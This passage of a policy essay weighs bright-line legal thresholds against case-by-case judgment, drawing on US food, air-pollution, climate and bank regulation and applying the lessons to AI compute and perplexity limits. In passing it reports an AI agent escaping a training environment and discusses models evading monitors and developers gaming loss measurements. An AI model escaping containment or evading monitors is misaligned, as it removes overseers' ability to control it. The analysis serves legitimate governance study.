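The clauses clearly produced overregulation in some cases, most recently that of Red No. 3, a dye used in sweets and cakes. The FDA ended its use in cosmetics in 1990 after studies found thyroid tumours in rats, but left its approval for food in place (Federal Register, 2025). An FDA spokesperson told the trade publication Ingredients Network that the agency had not acted on food because the studies raised no safety concerns.

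Campaigners petitioned the FDA in 2022 to apply the clause, and in January 2025 the agency revoked the dye's approval. The agency described this as "a matter of law" and said that the dye causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that people do not have (FDA, 2025). Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to change their recipes, and drug makers have a year longer. The law firm Keller and Heckman reports that the FDA rejected an objection from a company that uses the dye in tracers for checking whether medicated animal feed is evenly mixed.

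The evidence of underregulation is much weaker. The FDA delayed for 35 years, but if its scientists are right about the rat studies, consumers lost no protection. The same is true of the two cosmetic dyes. When officials avoid a ban because the danger is negligible, they are correcting the law's mistake. Evidence for the hypothesis would have to come from cases in which they also gave up a milder measure that would have helped.

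Real harm is most likely to come from substitution, when people replace a banned product with a more dangerous one. In 1987, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended one negligible-risk standard for all pesticide residues, partly because the Delaney clause could block a weak carcinogen while a pesticide with worse effects other than cancer stayed in use. William Reilly, then head of the EPA, gave the same warning after the 1992 ruling. Nobody seems to have counted how often farmers made such a switch.

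Budget shortfalls could also explain the EPA's slowness. A separate pesticide law, under which the agency weighs risks against benefits, required it to re-examine every older pesticide by 1997. By September 1995, it had finished about 30% of the active ingredients and expected to be seven years late. The Congressional Research Service reports that the EPA estimated it was $105 million short of the money needed for the work. Because the agency also fell far behind under this flexible law, it is hard to blame the rigid one for every delay.

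### Hazardous air pollutants before and after 1990

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the EPA decided which air pollutants to list as hazardous but had very little discretion afterwards. Once it had listed one, it had 180 days to propose emission standards and another 180 to make them final, unless it found that the pollutant was clearly not hazardous. The standards had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety".

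Read literally, the law required zero emissions of any carcinogen with no known safe level, which could mean closing whole industries. *The Trial of Hazardous Air Pollution Regulation* (1986) points out that this encouraged the EPA to be cautious about listing any pollutant, because strict regulation had to follow.

By 1981, the EPA had regulated four pollutants: asbestos, beryllium, mercury and vinyl chloride. It had listed three more and was studying another 36, with no regulation expected soon. By 1990, it had regulated seven. According to the environmental lawyer David Doniger, whom Mendeloff cites, the EPA waited almost three years to regulate vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC, after learning that it caused cancer in people. The agency did not want to defy the statute openly or to shut down the industries that used the gas.

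This case fits the hypothesis closely, because a milder standard would have been worth having. Equipment that could cut the plants' emissions was already available, and people living nearby breathed the gas while the agency hesitated. A milder standard would not have been worth having for a cosmetic dye with a risk of one in 19 billion.

However, the law was strict partly because of how people interpreted it. In 1987, the D.C. Circuit ruled that an "ample margin of safety" did not require eliminating all risk and that the EPA could decide which risks were acceptable. The agency could have argued for a milder reading earlier, but environmental groups might have sued, and it could not be sure of winning. Congress replaced the system three years after the ruling, so it is unclear whether a milder standard alone would have sped up the agency's work.

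In the 1990 amendments, Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and divided regulation into two stages. The EPA first sets standards based on technology. Graham, who directed Harvard's Center on Risk Analysis, describes the general idea as requiring each large plant to match the lowest emissions that a similar plant has already achieved. Nobody has to invent new equipment or agree on a safe dose. Then, within eight years, the EPA assesses the remaining risk and tightens the standard if necessary.

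The new system still had thresholds. The heaviest duties apply to a "major source", a site that could emit 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of any combination, according to AirKnowledge's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Handout*. Congress let the EPA lower these thresholds for particularly potent pollutants, which can be dangerous in smaller amounts.

By the mid-2000s, the EPA had issued roughly 100 standards covering about 170 kinds of industrial plant. The standards were several years late, but they were a sharp increase from the previous two decades, when the agency had regulated only seven pollutants.

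The milder first stage may not explain the whole increase, because Congress changed several other things at the same time. The EPA no longer had to prove that each pollutant belonged on the list. It had a schedule of deadlines, and if it missed one by too long, the states had to set limits plant by plant. It also now needed to know what the best factories emit, which is much easier to measure than how many cancers a low dose causes. Politics had also mattered before the change, because the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for new environmental rules in the early 1980s.

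Some of these explanations overlap with the hypothesis. Listing was difficult partly because its consequence was so strict, and companies with less to lose would have fought less over the science. The strict consequence was probably a major cause of the delay, though nobody can say how much it contributed.

### Greenhouse-gas permits

The Clean Air Act also requires permits for large sources of pollution, and Congress defined "large" in the statute. A factory needs a permit before construction if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant a year, or 100 tons if it is one of 28 listed kinds of plant. The threshold for operating permits is 100 tons.

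These numbers suit pollutants such as soot and sulphur dioxide. Carbon dioxide comes out of chimneys in far larger amounts, so an office block or a hotel with an ordinary boiler can exceed 100 tons. The problem became urgent after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Act. The EPA regulated emissions from cars in 2010, and on its reading of the law, this step automatically brought greenhouse gases into the permit system. It estimated what would happen if it applied the statutory numbers:

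| | Before | With greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits each year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost to authorities of construction permits | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | Under 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost to authorities of operating permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

The EPA responded in 2010 with the "Tailoring Rule." It raised the main limit for greenhouse gases to 100,000 tons a year, a thousand times the statutory figure for operating permits, and promised to consider smaller sources later. In effect, the agency created a graduated system where Congress had set a single threshold.

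In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the EPA could not raise the Clean Air Act's numerical permit thresholds for greenhouse gases. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that an agency may not rewrite clear statutory terms to suit its own view of how the law should work. The majority reasoned that if applying the original thresholds to greenhouse gases led to absurd results, the EPA should have concluded that these gases did not trigger the permit requirement at all.

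The Court still allowed the EPA, by seven votes to two, to require greenhouse-gas controls at plants that already needed a construction permit because of other pollutants. Those plants produced about 83% of greenhouse-gas emissions from stationary sources such as factories and power stations, compared with the roughly 86% that the Tailoring Rule would have covered.

The ruling is a clear example of foreclosure, since it removed a permit duty that would have applied only to the largest sources of greenhouse gases. But it reduced coverage by only three percentage points, because most large emitters of carbon dioxide also emit enough soot or sulphur to need a permit. The harm from a badly placed threshold can therefore depend on which other tests cover the same companies.

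The case gives mixed support to the hypothesis. In 2008, Stephen Johnson, who led the EPA under President George W. Bush, warned that the Clean Air Act was badly suited to greenhouse gases, partly because of its permit requirements. His warning suggests that the strict law discouraged action, but his successor went ahead with regulation the following year under the same statute, so the change of president seems to have mattered more than the statute's thresholds. The EPA could hardly ask Congress for better thresholds. *Strong Law, Timid Implementation* (2012) describes the Congress elected in 2010 as "openly hostile" to any regulation of greenhouse gases.

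The majority's reasoning also resembles what critics accuse officials of doing, because the judges read the category more narrowly to avoid applying a threshold that would have covered millions of buildings. Some AI laws create less need for such workarounds than others. The European Commission has express authority to change the 10^25 FLOP threshold, whereas California's technology department can only recommend a new number to the legislature.

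### Bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

US bank supervision is a useful test of whether replacing a rigid line with official discretion helps, as it should if rigid lines are the main problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to apply enhanced standards to every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis, and rules on how much cash and easily sold assets it must hold. The Fed could vary the standards among large banks, but it had little power to change the $50 billion threshold.

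Regional banks complained that the Dodd-Frank Act treated them too much like the largest Wall Street banks. By 2014, even Barney Frank, one of the two politicians the Act is named after, was saying that its $50 billion threshold was too low. He joined the board of a regional bank, Signature, the following year. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold and gave regulators discretion over banks in a band below it.

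| Assets of the banking group | 2010 law | 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion to $100 billion | Enhanced standards | Mostly exempt |
| $100 billion to $250 billion | Enhanced standards | Periodic stress tests, with the Fed deciding on other standards |
| $250 billion or more | Enhanced standards | Enhanced standards |

In principle, the middle band is what critics of all-or-nothing laws ask for, because the Fed could apply any enhanced standard to a bank in that band if the bank's risks justified it. In 2019, the Fed used this discretion mainly to reduce requirements, and it did so through a general rule with four categories of bank instead of assessing each bank individually.

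Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, tripled its assets from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. The old law would have put it under enhanced standards before most of that growth. Under the new rules, it entered the lowest of the four categories in 2021 and was exempt from the main liquidity rule, which requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Its first Fed stress test was due in 2024.

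Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a loss on selling some of them, customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Signature Bank failed two days later.

The Fed's review, published that April under its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, estimated that the bank would have fallen short of the old liquidity rule by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. A breach would have forced managers and supervisors to deal with the problem earlier. The review concluded that the lighter rules, together with pressure on supervisors to be less assertive, had made supervision less effective.

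There are good reasons not to blame the 2018 law alone. The review's first finding was that the bank's managers had neglected a basic risk. An earlier stress test might not have exposed that risk, because the Fed's 2022 scenario was a recession with falling interest rates. A 30-day liquidity rule also offers little protection when customers withdraw a fifth of a bank's assets in a day. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that a single board member, Barr, had overseen the review, and he did favour stricter rules.

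Supervisors also had milder tools but used them slowly, staying near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid while the danger grew. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, roughly three times as many as similar banks. In August 2022, officials began preparing an informal agreement that would have required the bank to improve its risk management, but they had still not delivered it seven months later.

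The lighter rules probably contributed to the failure, but nobody can show that the old ones would have prevented it. The case does show that a middle band protects people only if officials use it. Congress let the Fed tighten or relax the standards, and an administration that wanted less regulation appointed officials who relaxed them. Under the old law, they would have needed a vote in Congress to relax them that far.

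### How far do the four cases support the hypothesis?

Hazardous air pollutants provide the best evidence that all-or-nothing laws lead to too little regulation. The EPA delayed regulating substances that were doing real harm, and it regulated many more once Congress let it begin with moderate standards. Officials also evaded the strict rule in the Delaney clauses, but mostly where it protected nobody. The EPA was willing to regulate greenhouse gases, and the statute's numerical thresholds affected how it could do so more than whether it did.

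All four are well-known examples, and scholars tend to write more about strict laws that went wrong than about those that agencies applied without trouble, so these cases cannot show how often strictness leads to inaction. They support the more modest claim that severe and automatic consequences can make officials reluctant to classify something as dangerous, particularly when the classification is their own choice and affected companies have a lot to lose. But giving officials power to tailor the consequences can also weaken protection, because the companies that want lighter rules are usually better organised than the people who would benefit from stricter ones.

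Like the EPA's old power to list air pollutants, the European Commission's power to designate AI models below the compute threshold is discretionary, and using it imposes a whole set of duties at once. Those duties are far more flexible than a zero-emissions requirement, so the Commission has less reason to hesitate than the EPA had. If it still designates almost no models, even after warnings from its scientific panel, the strictness of the duties could be one explanation, and the size of the AI Office's staff could be another.

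## When does a bright line protect safety better than case-by-case judgment?

The older laws show that officials sometimes avoid applying rigid rules and sometimes use discretion to weaken protection. Which approach is safer depends on how much each costs to run and how often each leads to the wrong decision.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known account of the work each approach requires, distinguishes rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, because lawmakers must do the research in advance. Standards take more work to apply, because people have to predict what an authority will decide, and the authority then has to decide it.

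Lawmakers research a rule once, but a standard has to be interpreted in every case. A rule therefore works better when cases are frequent and similar, and a standard when they are rare and varied. By this reasoning, a closed list makes more sense for recruitment software, because many companies sell it in similar forms, than a fixed number does for the most advanced AI models, because they are few and change every few months.

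A company is also more likely to comply with a rule whose requirements it can learn cheaply than with a standard whose meaning becomes clear only in court.

Kaplow warns against confusing the choice between rules and standards with the choice between simple and complex laws. A detailed rule may catch few of the harmless cases that people often criticise rules for catching, and an official can apply a standard crudely. But a more detailed rule takes more work to write and understand.

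### Why should a small difference produce a jump?

In "Smooth and Bumpy Laws" (2014), the legal scholar Adam Kolber raised a separate problem: why should a gradual difference in the world produce a sudden jump in the law? In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), he compares a smooth law to a dimmer switch, where turning the knob a little changes the light a little. Under a bumpy law, a tiny change in conduct can have a drastic effect.

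Kolber accepts that the law must draw lines but argues that crossing one need not have dramatic effects. Someone who has barely committed a crime could receive a sentence that reflects this. Criminal law often doesn't work this way. Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* describes it as full of sudden jumps, although fairness and proportionality seem to call for smooth relationships.

The heavier the obligations a bright line triggers, the more harm it does if lawmakers put it in the wrong place. If crossing it brings only a day's paperwork, a slightly misplaced line does little harm.

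### A worked comparison

Suppose companies sell 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous. Lawmakers can sort them with a bright line or have officials review each one. The figures are invented. H is the harm from one dangerous system that escapes the law's duties.

| | Bright line | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems missed | 10 | 3 |
| Harmless systems caught | 90 | 20 |
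| Checking 1,000 systems | €1 million (€1,000 each) | €50 million (€50,000 each) |
| Needless duties, at €200,000 per harmless system | €18 million | €4 million |
| Harm from missed systems | 10H | 3H |
| Total | €19 million + 10H | €54 million + 3H |

Leaving harm aside, review costs €35 million more. In return, it catches seven more dangerous systems, so it is the better choice once 7H exceeds €35 million, or H exceeds €5 million. (The totals leave out the duties on dangerous systems, which cost nearly the same under both methods. Including them would raise the break-even point to €5.2 million.)

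People often assume that the worse the danger, the stronger the case for a firm line. In this example the opposite is true, because reviewers miss fewer dangerous systems and each miss matters more as H rises. Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Bright line | Review | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss 9 | €19 million + 10H | €54 million + 9H | Review, if H is above €35 million |
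| Reviewers miss 15 | €19 million + 10H | €54 million + 15H | The line, at every H |
| The line misses 20 | €19 million + 20H | €54 million + 3H | Review, if H is above about €2.1 million |
| Duties cost €50,000 | €5.5 million + 10H | €51 million + 3H | Review, if H is above €6.5 million |
| Duties cost €1 million | €91 million + 10H | €70 million + 3H | Review, at every H |

Severe harm is therefore a reason for a bright line only if reviewers would miss more dangerous systems than the line does. They easily could, because an official with hundreds of files and a deadline will skim some of them, a company can choose what to reveal about its product, and lobbying can push reviewers towards leniency.

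A bright line leaves companies less room to argue but gives them a fixed target. If the makers of 10 more dangerous systems learn to stay under the line, raising the number it misses to 20, case-by-case review becomes worthwhile at a much lower level of harm.

The last two rows are relevant to Kolber's question. When duties are cheap, the line is easier to defend because catching 90 harmless systems wastes little money. When duties cost €1 million, the line wastes so much on harmless systems that review is cheaper even if a missed system does no harm.

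The comparison can also include Kaplow's point about frequency. If H is €2 million, the line costs €39 million in total and review costs €60 million, so the line saves €21,000 per system. If the line costs €2.1 million more to draw up than a standard, the savings exceed that extra cost only if the line applies to more than 100 systems.

Nobody has real figures of this kind for AI. The number of dangerous systems that case-by-case reviewers approve is especially hard to estimate, because these systems look just like safe ones until something goes wrong.

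### Harm that nobody can undo

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for an international agreement on limits that AI must not cross, relies heavily on the danger of irreversible harm. Ahmet Üzümcü, a signatory and former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, wants to prevent AI from doing "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity" (Global Call for AI Red Lines). Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, head of the French Center for AI Safety, said when announcing the call that the goal was to prevent such risks instead of reacting to a major incident (HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025)).

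The risk of catastrophe is a good argument against standards that an authority applies only after people have acted. Courts can refine a duty of reasonable care from one car accident to the next, but they cannot do that if the first accident is a catastrophe.

Irreversible harm is a stronger argument for deciding early than for bright lines, because officials can also judge individual cases in advance. Medicines regulators assess each new drug before it goes on sale, and an AI regulator could license models in the same way.

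A line has an advantage when nobody can yet tell which systems are dangerous, because lawmakers can place it very cautiously. Suppose they move the line in the example so that it misses only two dangerous systems but catches 300 harmless ones. It then costs €61 million + 2H, which is less than review if H exceeds €7 million. Reviewers could also become stricter, for example by making companies prove that a system is safe. But with a new technology, they may have no reliable evidence to judge by, whereas a cautious line requires much less evidence. The drawback of a cautious line is that society loses the benefits of many harmless systems, which could include medical research as well as convenience features.

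### Commitment against pressure

Case-by-case judgments often have to be made when it is hard to refuse. By the time someone must decide whether a model is too dangerous, its developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and promised it to customers. A limit that everyone accepted a year earlier can make refusing easier, because the decision-maker only has to point out that the model exceeds it.

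OpenAI's recent experience gives some support to both bright lines and case-by-case judgment. The company says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI stopped without a legal limit requiring it to. However, it stopped only after the escape, and a company that loses ground to its rivals each time it pauses may be slower to do so again.

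A limit works as a commitment only if the people under pressure cannot easily change it. A statute is therefore a stronger commitment than an agency's rule, and a company's own policy is the weakest because the company can quickly rewrite it. But a badly set limit also lasts longer if it is hard to change, as US food regulators found with cancer-causing dyes.

### Agreements between rivals

Suppose two AI companies both want to slow down but fear losing to each other. They agree not to release a more powerful model without "adequate" safeguards. A year later, one releases such a model and says its safeguards are adequate. The other cannot tell whether this is cheating or an honest difference of opinion, and may abandon the agreement either way.

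A numerical limit avoids this dispute if both companies can check the number. A limit that tracks danger only roughly, but that both companies keep, may prevent more harm than an accurate one they abandon at the first disagreement. The same is true of rival countries, which have even less reason to trust each other's assurances.

Outside inspection can make case-by-case judgment checkable too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. If rivals trusted such evaluators, an agreement could require adequate safeguards and let the evaluators decide what counts as adequate. Until something like this works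 across several companies, a numerical threshold is probably the safer basis for an agreement.

### Red lines between governments

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during a session of the UN General Assembly. Its announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), calls on governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. The campaign wants these limits to be "clear and verifiable" and robustly enforced. As of early December 2026, governments do not seem to have reached such an agreement.

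A clear rule can still be hard to verify. An agreement never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, would be clear, and even a very rigid version would do little harm because it would sacrifice almost nothing of value. But it would be difficult to verify, because countries do not show foreign inspectors how their nuclear command systems work. A limit on the computing power in a data centre would be easier to verify, since large data centres are hard to hide, but it is much further removed from the harm people want to prevent.

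Other possible red lines look bright but still require case-by-case judgment. Nearly everyone could sign a ban on AI that humans cannot control, but someone would have to decide what counts as control, much as the EU's bans leave authorities to decide what counts as "significant" harm. Such a ban could still be useful as a shared principle, but it would not give a government under pressure a fixed limit to hold to, and a rival could always claim to comply.

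Segerie suggests that countries that cannot agree on what they want from AI should at least agree on what it must never do. That seems realistic for practices with few legitimate uses, but it is harder for general capabilities, because a model good enough at biology to help design a weapon may also be good enough to help design a vaccine.

### A limit measured by perplexity

Two recent OpenAI proposals concern general capabilities. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

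Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. For each token, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

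Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, takes the view that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that the methods that turn the model into a product are mostly ways of harnessing it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of roughly 2, assuming natural logarithms), though he does not know which abilities. He also expects current methods of checking models' behaviour to become less reliable. He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

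In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose two general principles: limits should evolve, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

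That is a fair description of what binds anyone today, but the proposal's design is clear. A developer would have to stop at a numerical limit and could continue once its safeguards were judged sufficient. The second step would come under pressure because a company that has reached the limit has every reason to argue that its safeguards are sufficient. Unless the milestone is as concrete as Pachocki wants, the agreement could fail in the same way as the one about "adequate" safeguards.

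### What perplexity gets right

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who calls perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects gains from more efficient training. These gains are large. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

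There is also some evidence that abilities jump at particular levels of loss, which would answer Kolber's question about why the law should jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. Models with the same loss performed equally well, whatever their size, and on some tasks models did no better than random guessing until their loss fell below a certain level.

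Lawmakers or developers could use this only if they knew in advance where the dangerous jumps are. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki admits much the same about the next abilities. A perplexity limit would therefore be a precautionary line, placed early because nobody knows where the danger starts.

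### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published loss figures for the company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Developers can change the loss figure through how they train the model and format the test. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

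The figures for four OpenAI models illustrate the first drawback. The index combines results on many tasks, and a higher score means a more capable model.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have been both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, because it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned of a similar gap in laws tied to the scale of pretraining.

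Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a cap would slow AI progress, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At constant perplexity, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best such models overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though the plausible range for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. The slowdown could also be smaller, because companies facing a cap would move staff and computing power into work that it did not restrict. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

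Even half the speed could be valuable if researchers used the time to improve monitoring. But the companies would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Each now uses its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' scores fall but not the scores themselves. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic also splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71, and only the second looks close to Pachocki's danger zone.

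Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text with a Z, yet it could be extremely capable. An evaluator would notice that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives, and evaluators could make manipulation harder by testing every company's models on the same secret texts.

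Kaplan would rather combine measures of a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are much closer to the dangers people worry about, so a limit built on them should miss fewer dangerous models. They also bring back judgment, because someone has to decide whether a model that scores high on general capability and low on evading monitors is over the limit, and a rival can dispute the answer. In such cases, independent evaluators with good access might well improve on a perplexity cap, but a company judging its own model during a race could easily do worse.

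## Which legal designs combine a clear line with tailored duties?

A law can use a bright line to decide which systems receive scrutiny and use judgment to decide what their makers must do. Five proposals combine the two in different ways, and it helps to apply each to the CV-ranking tool and to a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU's compute threshold.

### A line that triggers an evaluation

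In the simplest design, crossing the line brings only a duty to have the system evaluated, and the result determines the other duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes such a two-stage system. Training compute determines which AI models are evaluated, and the rules for releasing them depend on the dangers found. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) also recommend pairing compute with capability tests, which track risk more closely than compute does.

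Suppose that evaluating the model costs its developer €200,000 and the full systemic-risk duties cost €5 million a year (both figures are invented). Crossing the line would at first cost the developer only the €200,000. If the tests showed that the model was unusually good at cyberattacks, the developer would have to guard against that misuse. If they showed nothing worrying, the developer would have no further duties until it changed the model. The AI Act also requires an evaluation, but it imposes the other three duties at the same time, and a good result does not end them.

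The Annex III list could be the filter for hiring tools. Every product under the recruitment entry, including the exempt CV organiser, would be tested for bias, and only those that did badly would face further duties. The test would be the intermediate measure that the Act lacks for the organiser.

The weakness of this design is that it relies heavily on the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if dangerous properties trigger legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for them. A compulsory evaluation forces developers to look, but they still benefit from a weak test, so an independent party would have to run or check it.

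The filter can also let capable models through. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, which probably took well under 10^26 FLOP to train but beat many leading models of 2024 at coding and mathematics. A filter at California's threshold would probably have missed it. Arnold and Bernardo defend compute by pointing out that models with more training compute tend to do better when given the same computing power for answering. This supports testing the largest models first, but it doesn't show that smaller ones are safe.

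### Scoring each system's situation

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, in *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, propose judging an AI system by its circumstances instead of its field of use. They wrote about a 2023 draft of the AI Act, but the final law kept the fixed categories they criticise. Under their method, the same system could be minimal-risk in one setting and high-risk in another. They borrow the method from climate research, which traces risk to four factors:

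- hazard, the source of possible harm, such as biased training data;
- exposure, meaning the people, property and rights that the hazard could reach;
- vulnerability, meaning whatever makes those people more likely to suffer harm;
- response, the protections that already exist.

The factors interact, so separate problems can add up, make each other worse, or set off new ones. In the ranking tool, for example, training data with few women might combine with a model that copies past decisions too closely. The resulting harm would be worse for applicants who are unemployed and belong to a group that employers already tend to reject. Careful human review would reduce that harm.

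A second step weighs this risk against what the rules would cost the system's users, with a formula adapted from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. If the two interests matter equally in the abstract, the formula reduces to *W* = *I* / *C*. *I* is how much a category's rules interfere with the system's purpose, and *C* is how important it is to protect people in this situation. Novelli and colleagues suggest that *W* should be between 1 and 4. A lower result means that the rules are too soft, and a higher one that they are too strict. On their scales, the formula gives:

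| Importance of protection (*C*) | Minimal-risk rules (*I* = 1) | Limited-risk rules (*I* = 2) | High-risk rules (*I* = 4) | Ban (*I* = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1, fits | 2, fits | 4, fits | 16 |
| Moderate (2) | 0.5 | 1, fits | 2, fits | 8 |
| Severe (4) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1, fits | 4, fits |
| Major (16) | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1, fits |

If the danger to applicants is severe, both the high-risk rules and a ban fit, so the formula alone doesn't determine which applies. Gasiola and colleagues read the Act as calling for the lowest category that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, here the high-risk category.

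They also show that the reported probability of harm depends heavily on how probability is defined. Suppose the ranking tool treats one applicant in 1,000 unfairly and handles 100,000 a year. Its provider can truthfully report a 0.1% chance of harm per application, or about 100 unfair decisions a year. A provider could also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues therefore recommend asking for estimates under several definitions.

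Probability and severity can also be combined in different ways. Multiplying them gives the expected harm, but this can make a rare catastrophe look minor. A harm of severity 10,000 with a one-in-a-million chance scores 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 for a harm of severity 1 with a 5% chance. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator first identifies the gravest harms and then considers how likely they are.

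Scoring would make the compute threshold largely irrelevant for a general-purpose model, because the risk would depend on how people used it. But its developer could hardly score every possible use before release.

Scoring would also make the law much less predictable for the makers of hiring tools. Novelli and colleagues accept that nobody can set compulsory values for fundamental rights in advance, and one of their worked examples uses an importance of 8, which is not on their scale. They want EU lawmakers to set the main factors and national authorities to judge individual cases, which could produce different answers in different countries. The score would only determine which of four existing sets of rules applies. A CV organiser that moved up to "limited risk" would have transparency duties but still no bias test, unless lawmakers created the subcategories that Novelli and colleagues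 suggest as an alternative.

### A failure rate that the provider must demonstrate

In aviation, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes similar limits for AI. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to, and the provider would have to show statistically that its system stays within the limit.

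The test makes many slightly altered copies of a real input and records how confident the system is in its strongest wrong answer for each copy. If these values follow a bell curve, the curve gives the chance that a random alteration will cause an error. The tester repeats this for a random sample of inputs and averages the results, without needing access to the inside of the model.

The average might be low by luck, so Levy and Perl add a margin based on a result called Hoeffding's inequality. In its standard form, the upper bound is

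*p* + √(ln(1/*α*) / 2*n*),

where *p* is the average failure rate in the test, *n* is the number of inputs in the sample, and *α* is the accepted chance that the true rate is above the bound. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

Suppose the limit for the ranking tool is 1% and *α* is also 1%. With 50,000 inputs, the margin is 0.68 percentage points, so a tool with a measured rate of 0.3% passes, since the two add up to 0.98%. With 10,000 inputs, the margin alone is 1.52 points, so even a tool with no measured failures could not pass.

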